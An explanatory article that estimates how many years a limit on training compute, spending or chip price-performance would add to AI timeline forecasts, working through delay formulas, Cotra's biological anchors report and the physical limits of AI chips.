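# How many years a hardware ceiling would add to AI timelines

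## What is a hardware ceiling, and in what sense does it buy years?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing most office work as well as a professional. Many of these forecasts start from the amount of computation used to train an AI model, which is the number of arithmetic operations that specialised chips perform during training. That number has risen steeply for more than a decade, and models trained with more operations have generally performed better. A hardware ceiling is an upper limit on this computation. It could arise because chips stop improving, investors run out of money, factories and power stations fall behind, or governments forbid training above a certain size. Any of these would flatten the trend that forecasters extrapolate and so push back their dates.

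How far back depends first on how fast computation is growing now. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that computation for frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x a year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was similar, at 4x to 5x a year.

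### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the peak speed of one Nvidia H800 chip at 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second and assumes that ordinary training gets 15% to 35% of that peak. At 30%, ten thousand of these chips running for 100 days do about 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost $48 million. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, took between 1×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run, though developers now rarely publish the number.

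An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Growth of 5x a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5. Using orders of magnitude lets us combine trends by adding them instead of multiplying growth factors, so trends of 0.7 and 0.5 orders of magnitude a year combine to 1.2.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI has used a central estimate of 3x a year, with a range from 2x to 6x. At 3x, a result that takes 9×10²⁵ FLOP this year takes 3×10²⁵ next year and 1×10²⁵ the year after.

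Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. Tom Davidson, in a report on the speed of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10²⁷ effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

A developer uses only part of its compute on the final training runs of released models. Experiment compute, which it uses for research runs that look for better algorithms, seems to be the larger part. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of that to the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they find 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder also includes synthetic data and unreleased models, so it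 overstates the share used for experiments. These percentages are also shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably lower.

### What makes training compute grow

The growth can be split in two ways, and a ceiling looks different in each. The first split is between spending and price-performance. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5x a year and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys rises 1.49x. Multiplied, they give 5.2x, close to the measured 5x. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.54 a year from spending and 0.17 from price-performance, so about three quarters of the growth comes from developers spending more. The close match is partly luck, since the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023 and moves in jumps as new chip generations arrive.

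The other way to split growth in training compute is by physical factors. For an earlier set of models, whose training compute grew about 4.2x a year, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the length of the run 1.53x. Run length is part of spending in the first split, because a developer who keeps the same chips busy for twice as long pays roughly twice as much. Under a hardware ceiling, it should be counted separately, because longer runs get more FLOP out of chips that a developer already has.

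Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for much longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond about nine months stop making sense, because a developer would do better to wait and start later with better chips and algorithms. Run length has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the growth in training compute would drop from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by spending more on chips.

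### What a restriction can restrict

People use "ceiling" for several different restrictions. One is a fixed maximum, which doesn't affect growth until compute reaches it. If the maximum were 100 times today's largest run, training compute would grow 5x a year for 2.9 years and then stop. Another is a limit on the growth rate. If training compute grew 2.5x a year from now on, it would take five years to increase a hundredfold and would then keep growing. A freeze sets the maximum at today's level, and a cut sets it lower. Cutting runs to a tenth of today's size would set developers back about 17 months on the current trend, although the models they had already trained would still exist.

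The world's stock of AI compute would keep growing even if annual spending on chips were frozen. The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers added about 13 million of those during the year. If they repeated that purchase every year, with no improvement in the chips and none retired, the stock would still double in a year and a half.

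A ceiling must also specify what it limits, which could be all the chips in existence, the stock that one company uses, or a single training run. A ceiling on the world's chips would not limit the leading developers immediately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, compared with about 5x for training compute. If the world total stopped growing, the two companies could still expand about fivefold by taking over everyone else's chips, which equals one year of growth in training compute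 at the current rate.

A ceiling on a single company has to count all the chips it uses, including rented ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Within the company, training, experiments and serving users compete for the same chips. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. OpenAI's 2024 split was similar, with $1.8 billion for serving users and $5 billion for research and development.

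These proportions let a company with a frozen stock of chips keep increasing the size of its final runs for a while. A developer that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could raise that to a half, and so train a model with five times as much compute without buying a chip. It would lose almost half of its experiments, and probably some of its algorithmic progress. Under a legal limit on the size of one run, by contrast, final runs stop growing, but experiment compute and the number of users a company can serve are free to rise.

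### Three meanings of "years"

When someone says a ceiling is "five years away" or "buys five years", the number can refer to different quantities. Headroom is how long growth at current rates would take to reach the ceiling. Delay is how much later developers reach a given capability with the ceiling than they would have without it. The slowdown factor is the time between two capability levels with the ceiling, divided by the time between them without it.

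For example, suppose training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.5, and the ceiling on training compute is 100 times today's level. Headroom, the time until compute reaches the ceiling, is then 2.9 years, whatever the capability in question. Assume also, for now, that algorithms keep improving at the same pace after compute stops growing.

| Effective compute the capability needs, relative to today | Years without the ceiling | Years with it | Delay in years |
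|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100,000x | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000x | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The capability in the top row arrives before compute reaches the ceiling, so there are 2.9 years of headroom and no delay. A government that imposed this ceiling to postpone that capability would fail. For later capabilities, the delay grows with the distance to the target. The delay in the bottom row is close to 2.9 years only by coincidence. Between the last two rows, the unrestricted path takes ten months and the restricted path takes two years, a slowdown factor of 2.4. Once compute is flat, that factor stays constant for more distant targets, while the delay keeps growing.

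### Capability as an amount of effective compute

Forecasters, like the table, state a capability as a quantity of effective compute, which puts dollars, chip prices and the quality of algorithms on one scale. For example, a forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 multiplies projected spending on the largest training run by projected FLOP per dollar to get physical FLOP, then multiplies that by the gain from algorithms to get effective FLOP. The forecast date is the year in which effective FLOP passes an estimated requirement. To add a ceiling, one limits one factor and calculates how much longer the others need to reach the requirement.

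The 2023 model already included ceilings. It capped spending on one run at a small share of world output (0.0137% to 1.46%). It also capped the total gain from algorithms, with a median limit of about five orders of magnitude, based on a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. With these limits, the model's median date for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution was 2029, but its 90th percentile was 2084. The long tail probably comes from simulations in which the trends flattened before reaching the requirement. Epoch AI did not offer those dates as its considered view, and they are more useful for showing how limits on inputs affect a forecast than as predictions.

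There are good reasons to distrust the common scale, and Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, lists several himself. His framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to build human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and that later algorithms only lower that amount. It doesn't include training data or the environments in which models practise as inputs, or allow for a discovery that replaces the current approach. The assumption that algorithms can substitute for compute matters far more under a hardware ceiling than in an ordinary forecast. In the bottom row of the table, compute contributes a factor of 100, and algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 10,000.

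The requirement is very uncertain. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In the example above, counting from today, the ceiling causes no delay at the low end of that range and more than five years of delay at the high end.

Training compute may not track capability closely. GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer), against 6 points a year for models without that training.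 Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute. It is fair to count reasoning as an algorithmic gain that made effective compute rise faster, but doing so infers effective compute from the capability it is supposed to predict. A legal maximum at the size of GPT-4.5's training run would have left OpenAI free to train GPT-5, though a freeze on its total research compute at the 2024 level might have hindered it.

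## How is a ceiling converted into years of delay?

Effective compute is an imperfect scale, but it turns the question of delay into a short calculation. Measure everything in orders of magnitude. Let D be the distance to the target, meaning how much more effective compute the capability needs than today's largest training run has. Let c be the yearly growth of training compute, and a the yearly gain from better algorithms. Without a ceiling, effective compute grows by c + a each year, and developers reach the target after

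D / (c + a) years.

Now let K be the most that training compute can still grow. Developers get K from compute however long they wait, and the other D − K has to come from algorithms. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, that takes

(D − K) / a years.

This expression holds only if the ceiling binds, that is, if compute hits it before developers reach the target. On the unrestricted path, compute grows by cD/(c + a) before the target arrives, so a ceiling higher than that changes nothing. For a lower ceiling, subtracting the unrestricted time from the restricted time gives

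delay = (cD/(c + a) − K) / a.

The part in brackets is the growth in compute that developers would have used but now can't. Dividing it by a gives the extra years of algorithmic progress needed to make up for it.

### A worked example

A capability that needs a million times today's effective compute has a D of 6. Epoch AI's growth rates of 5x a year for training compute and 3x for algorithms give a c of 0.699 and an a of 0.477. Without a ceiling, reaching the capability takes 6/(0.699 + 0.477), or 5.1 years. Training compute grows about 3,700x in that time, so a ceiling above that level causes no delay.

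With a ceiling of 100x, K is 2 and algorithms have to supply four orders of magnitude. At 0.477 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 8.4 years, and the delay is 3.3 years. The earlier example with the same target and ceiling gave a delay of 3.0 years only because it rounded 0.477 up to 0.5.

The restricted and unrestricted paths are identical for the first 2.9 years, as compute grows 100x and algorithms improve about 23x. A further gain of roughly 430x is then needed. Developers without a ceiling achieve it in 2.2 years, while those at the ceiling need 5.5 years because they can only improve algorithms.

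Lowering the ceiling by one more order of magnitude, from 100x to 10x, adds 1/a years, which is 2.1 years here. How fast compute grew before it stopped doesn't affect the date under the ceiling, but it does affect the delay, because it determines the date without a ceiling. The delay is shorter if compute growth would have slowed anyway. For example, if training runs stop getting longer and compute growth falls to 3.6x a year, the unrestricted path takes 5.8 years and the same 100x ceiling adds only 2.6 years.

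These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows D for the capabilities people argue about, and 100x is a round number, not an estimate of where chips or money run out.

### Separate limits on money and chips

A single K leaves out the reason that compute stops growing. To separate money from chips, split c into s, the yearly growth of spending, and h, the yearly growth of price-performance. Let M and H be the most that spending and price-performance can still grow. The target date is then the number of years t that solves

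D = min(st, M) + min(ht, H) + at.

Here "min" means the smaller of the two values in the brackets. Each input follows its trend until it has grown by its limit, then stays constant.

Suppose price-performance improves 1.4x a year, so h is 0.146. For compute to grow 5x a year, spending must then grow about 3.6x a year, so s is 0.553. If spending can rise only tenfold, M is 1 and developers reach the limit after 1.8 years. From then on, chips and algorithms together add 0.623 orders of magnitude a year. The five orders of magnitude that spending doesn't supply take 5/0.623, or 8.0 years, and chips improve about 15x in that time. If chips can improve only 10x, H is also 1, and the target takes 4/0.477, or 8.4 years. A 100x ceiling on compute gives the same result, because once spending and price-performance have both reached their limits, the delay depends only on their product, which here is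 10 times 10.

| Limit on spending | Limit on price-performance | Years to target | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.1 | 0 |
| None | 10x | 5.1 | 0 |
| None | No further improvement | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| 10x | None | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 10x | 10x | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 10x | No further improvement | 10.5 | 5.4 |

The spending limit causes more delay than the chip limit because spending supplies almost four fifths of the growth in compute, and a tenfold limit ends that contribution within two years. Chips that improve 1.4x a year take 6.8 years to become ten times better, so a tenfold limit on chips affects only the last stretch before the target. With both limits in place, removing only the chip limit brings the target forward by 0.4 years, while removing only the spending limit eliminates the whole 3.3-year delay.

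A hardware ceiling adds more delay when spending is limited. If chips stopped improving today, developers with unlimited funds would be delayed by only 0.7 years, because they could buy more chips instead. Developers who could only increase spending tenfold would be delayed by 2.5 years. A ceiling also adds more delay when the target is more distant. If D were 10 and spending could rise tenfold, reaching the target would take 14.4 years with unlimited chip improvement and 16.8 years if chips could only improve tenfold.

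In the equation, each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit, then stops. Real trends rarely stop so abruptly, and Epoch AI's 2023 model uses a smoother curve. When the original trend would have reached the limit, spending in the model is at 63% of that limit and still rising slowly. The shortfall is 0.2 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about five months of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, and it soon shrinks to almost nothing. For targets years beyond the ceiling, as in the example, the simpler equation therefore gives almost the same date.

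### Cotra's biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, made this kind of calculation standard. The report is usually called the biological anchors report, or Bio Anchors. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, calls it "the forecast I find most informative for transformative AI".

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She began with the compute that training would take using 2020 algorithms. Nobody had built such a system, so she based her guesses on biology, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. These guesses span many orders of magnitude, so her D is a probability distribution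 instead of a single number. For each future year, she then calculated the probability that affordable compute would exceed the requirement.

Affordable compute in Cotra's model depends on the same three inputs as in the two-limit equation. *Transformative AI and Compute*, which analyses the model, says that each input improves exponentially before levelling off. Her model therefore has a third limit, on the total gain from algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasons for most of the values.

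| Input | Path | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | After about six orders of magnitude, by 2100 |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, about $100 billion in 2040 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
| Algorithms | Compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | After five orders of magnitude at most |

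With these inputs, the model gives a 46% probability that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050, and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050.

#### Price-performance

From 2008 to 2018, price-performance grew more slowly than in earlier decades. Cotra thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but she didn't want to extrapolate from one slow decade to a period several times as long. Nvidia's A100 chip, new in 2020, also suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years instead of 3.5. Six orders of magnitude of improvement by 2100 is half as many as the industry had achieved in the previous 60 years.

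*Transformative AI and Compute* lists the sources of a 144-fold gain in compute per dollar over roughly the first 20 years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chip designs that suit deep learning, for example by calculating with fewer digits, contribute 6. Cheaper chips contribute the remaining factor of 8, because research costs and sale prices can be spread over more years when designs change slowly, and larger production runs lower the cost further. Compute per dollar can therefore keep rising for some time after chips stop getting faster.

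Epoch AI's 2023 model also assumes that developers keep chips longer when performance improves more slowly, which reduces the effect of a hardware ceiling. They use a chip for about three years if performance improves 30% a year, and for 12 years if it doesn't improve at all. Each chip then does four times as much computation for the same purchase price, which is equivalent to 1.3 years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year. The real gain is probably smaller, because the model counts only the price of the chip and not electricity. Developers would also have to wait years for older chips to accumulate.

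Cotra considered her hardware forecast the part of her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. She thought the forecast was most plausible until about 2040. She said she would bet on price-performance eventually rising past the plateau in her model, perhaps through optical computing, which uses light instead of electrical signals.

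#### Spending

Cotra reached $1 billion in 2025 by assuming that the cost of the largest training run would double every six months. For 2040, she asked how much a company could raise if it believed it was close to transformative AI. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and were worth about ten times as much. She guessed that one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. A whole project, including salaries, data and experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run. She settled on $100 billion for that run.

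The long-run limit on spending is based on the cost of government megaprojects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. She allowed 1% of GDP for a single training run. This limit grows with GDP, but slowly. In the example with tenfold limits on both spending and chips, letting the spending limit grow 3% a year would bring the target forward by only 0.2 years. Over 80 years, the same growth would raise the limit tenfold.

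#### Algorithms

Cotra based her algorithmic term mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She admitted that she had spent less time on this term than on any other major part of her model.

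### Which inputs events overtook

By early 2026, most people in the field thought Cotra's median of 2050 was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error mostly to algorithms, citing John Crox's 2025 comparison of Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates of actual growth. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3x. For effective compute as a whole, Cotra had expected growth of 3.6x a year, and Epoch AI estimated 10.7x.

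Growth of six orders of magnitude takes 10.8 years at 3.6x a year and 5.8 years at 10.7x. Correcting only the algorithmic rate shortens the 10.8 years to 6.5, so that rate accounts for more than four fifths of the error. Part of the rest comes from training runs getting longer, which Cotra left out.

Her spending forecast has held up well so far. At the chip speed and rental price behind the $48 million run described earlier, the 5×10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, would cost roughly $900 million. But her forecast after 2025 looks much too slow. She has spending take 15 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion, while training costs would reach $100 billion around 2029 if they kept rising 3.5x a year.

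Cotra's growth rate for price-performance was about right, but her starting point was too low, and she corrected it in 2022. The A100 offered two to three times as much compute per dollar as the older chip she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers had learned to keep chips busy about half the time instead of a third. Together, these corrections multiply compute per dollar by 6 to 14. In the same year, she moved her median for transformative AI to 2040.

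Hadshar's comparison shows roughly how much the two hardware inputs matter in Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. About 30 of them answered the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. Their median forecasts implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years and compute prices would halve every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 years for both in Cotra's model. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. With their values, the model's median moves from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar finds that slower growth in spending is the largest reason for the delay, which agrees with the simpler two-limit example.

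The superforecasters' spending forecasts proved too low almost immediately. Their median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at $61 million. They also seem not to have believed the model as a whole, since they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. The 40-year shift still measures how strongly Cotra's forecast responds to assumptions about spending and chips.

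Chips mattered more in Cotra's 2020 forecast than they do in an example that starts today. Astral Codex Ten describes her forecast as crossing a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, of which price-performance could supply up to six. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected at the time that her model did little more than assume that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that the relevant AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. Because the remaining gap is smaller and spending is growing so fast, a limit on chips has less time to take effect.

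### The constant rate of algorithmic progress

Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress would have caused a much larger error in a forecast with a hardware ceiling. At her rate of 1.3x a year, the unrestricted path in the worked example lengthens from 5.1 to 7.4 years. The path with a 100x ceiling lengthens from 8.4 to 35 years, because further progress depends entirely on algorithms once compute stops growing. Her limit on the total gain from algorithms also matters more under a ceiling. With the 100x ceiling, algorithms have to improve 10,000x, so developers would never reach the target if the limit were 1,000x.

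The formula also assumes that a stays the same after the ceiling binds. Cotra's model doesn't link the two either. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes her algorithmic term as "a steady exponential decline" in the compute that training requires. It presents Davidson's model, which builds on hers but replaces that term. A steady rate may be a reasonable approximation while compute, research budgets and algorithms all grow together, as they did in the years Epoch AI measured. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on the same chips. If a ceiling also slows those experiments, a falls and (D − K)/a underestimates the time to the target.

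## How much better can AI chips still get?

The worked examples used made-up values for H, the limit on price-performance. A realistic value depends on which sources of recent gains can't be repeated and on the physical limits of the rest.

### Current rates of improvement

The 49% yearly growth in price-performance since 2023 is an average over all AI chips sold, weighted by spending, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gains nothing on this measure. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. A dollar therefore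 buys 37 times as much computing performance, which also works out to average growth of 49% a year.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) released between 2007 and 2025. They found that 16-bit operations per second per dollar grew 41% a year, though this figure excludes about a third of the chips, whose launch prices they couldn't find. Among each year's fastest chips, operations per second per watt grew 55% a year. An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year. For the models that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year. A reasonable summary for AI chips is growth of 40% to 50% a year.

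The speed of a single chip has grown faster, at 62% a year, but part of that growth comes from chips getting bigger and more expensive. The 62% figure therefore overstates how quickly the computing power that a fixed budget can buy has grown.

### Gains that can happen only once

Nvidia advertises a thousandfold gain in AI performance between 2016 and 2024, sometimes called Huang's law after its chief executive. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one, which can also skip some multiplications by zero. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so lower precision accounts for a factor of four and skipping zeros for another factor of two, which leaves about 130x from other improvements. Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, and each halving reduces accuracy.

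Specialised circuits are another gain of this kind. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers in one step. Together with the 16-bit circuits it had introduced a year earlier, they made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster. Nvidia is now cutting back the 64-bit circuits, which scientific simulations need but AI doesn't. This frees area for AI circuits, but the gain is limited because a chip's area is finite. Chips designed for narrower jobs can still gain something. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI's own chip for running finished models does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300.

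Lower profit margins could also bring a one-time improvement in price-performance. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much computation per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, while most buyers also pay Nvidia's margin.

Packaging, which means joining several pieces of silicon into one chip, is harder to classify. Manufacturing equipment limits the size of a single piece, and Nvidia's largest chips had almost reached that limit before Blackwell joined two pieces together. The second piece makes the chip faster, but the buyer pays for both. Gains per dollar come from side benefits, such as a smaller share of defective pieces when each piece is smaller. Manufacturers can add more silicon by stacking layers, until they can no longer remove the heat.

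Of the ways to improve chips, only shrinking transistors has produced gains for decades. The number of transistors that fit on a square millimetre rose more than 30-million-fold in 50 years, doubling about every two years. Shrinking also has the clearest physical limit.

### The minimum energy of a computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one joule is enough to erase roughly 3×10²⁰ bits.

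Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts the limit of 3×10²⁰ bit erasures per joule into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. Intermediate steps bring the total to about 10. Dividing 3×10²⁰ by 10 gives 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

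The figure for current chips is slightly too high. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, draws 1,100 watts and does about 4.5×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 4×10¹² per joule. It passes 10¹³ per joule only with 4-bit numbers. If both the chip and the limit are measured in 8-bit operations, the gap is closer to seven orders of magnitude. The difference of half an order hardly matters, because no known design comes anywhere near the limit.

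Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so its output doesn't determine its inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough bits to run backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum. Engineers would also have to recover the electrical energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat at every step, which requires moving charge slowly. Each chip would therefore do less per second, and developers would need more chips. At current prices this is a bad trade, because the chips cost far more than the electricity. Reversible computing matters for estimates of what physics ultimately permits, but there is little reason to expect it within the period most AI forecasts cover.

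### Ordinary silicon

Almost all current chips use a technology called CMOS. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS can become by adding up the energy that one 4-bit operation needs.

Ho and colleagues began with the transistors. To store a bit reliably, a transistor needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, or random heat motion will flip the bit. They allow 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 5×10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

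Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. The amount depends on the number of wires, their length, their capacitance per unit length and the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter, but transistors that run at very low voltages leak current and make errors. Ho and colleagues use a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 today. With the middle value for each factor, the wires need about as much energy as the transistors.

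Drawing all these quantities at random from their ranges gives a central estimate for the limit of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, from 2022, Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. They find that CMOS can become 207 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Comparing the same limit with the B300's actual 4-bit speed avoids the assumption and leaves room for about a 370-fold improvement, even though the B300 is a newer chip. Forethought's estimate of about two orders of magnitude within current technology comes from the same research, so it isn't independent support.

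A limit on energy efficiency caps price-performance only through the cost of electricity. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chips became free, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computation. If they also became 207 times as energy-efficient, it would buy about 2,300 times as much, and further gains would need cheaper electricity. Cotra's plateau, a million times the 2020 level, is well beyond this, so reaching it would require either very cheap power or a successor to CMOS.

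Transistor size gives an earlier limit. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used data on 1,948 GPUs to model speed from transistor size and the number of cores (units that calculate in parallel). In its model, transistors stop shrinking at around 0.7 to 3 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. Designers can then add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until about 2033. The final speed is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ 32-bit FLOP per second, about 3 to 30 times the roughly 3.5×10¹³ reached by Nvidia's RTX 3090, a top graphics card of 2020.

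That range is a poor guide to AI chips because the model leaves out Tensor Cores and stacked designs. With its Tensor Cores, the H100 already does almost 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. The forecast of when shrinking ends is more useful, though it extrapolates the names of manufacturing processes, which no longer match real dimensions. Neighbouring transistor gates in a "3 nm" process are 48 nanometres apart. In the semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, that distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

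### Memory

These limits all apply to arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading a single bit from external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations. To save energy, chips use each number many times before fetching another. The 207x estimate mostly covers the short wires inside the arithmetic units, so a complete chip would probably reach its limit sooner.

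Memory is also improving more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that across Nvidia's data-centre chips, external memory bandwidth grew 23% a year, compared with 62% for the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Developers therefore have to reuse each number they fetch from memory more often every year or leave arithmetic units idle. The bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor, has grown somewhat faster, at 27% a year since 2016, but this memory is expensive and hard to make. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processors, held back the production of AI chips in 2025.

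Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Newer systems probably move data better, which FLOP counts don't measure.

Signal delays set a separate limit on training. Larger models need more sequential steps, and faster arithmetic doesn't remove the delay between them. Epoch AI estimates that, with current GPU systems, this limit is at least 3×10³⁰ FLOP, about 6,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 3×10³⁰ FLOP in a little over five years.

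### Is scaling near its end?

In a 2023 essay for Asterisk magazine, Sarah Constantin argued that transistors would stop shrinking within a decade, for two independent reasons. Below a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, heat starts to switch silicon transistors at random, and the light used to print circuits can't make patterns much finer than it already does. She expected the industry to reach both limits around 2030. In her account, the economic benefit of shrinking transistors had already ended in 2011, when the cost per transistor stopped falling.

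If Constantin is right about cost, almost all of the 37-fold gain in computation per dollar since 2016 came from using transistors better, through specialised circuits and simpler arithmetic, rather than from cheaper transistors. Those gains eventually run out. Constantin thought that stacking could increase density at least tenfold by 2030 and that specialised designs might provide up to another tenfold gain. She was much less sure about replacing transistors with optical switches or other devices.

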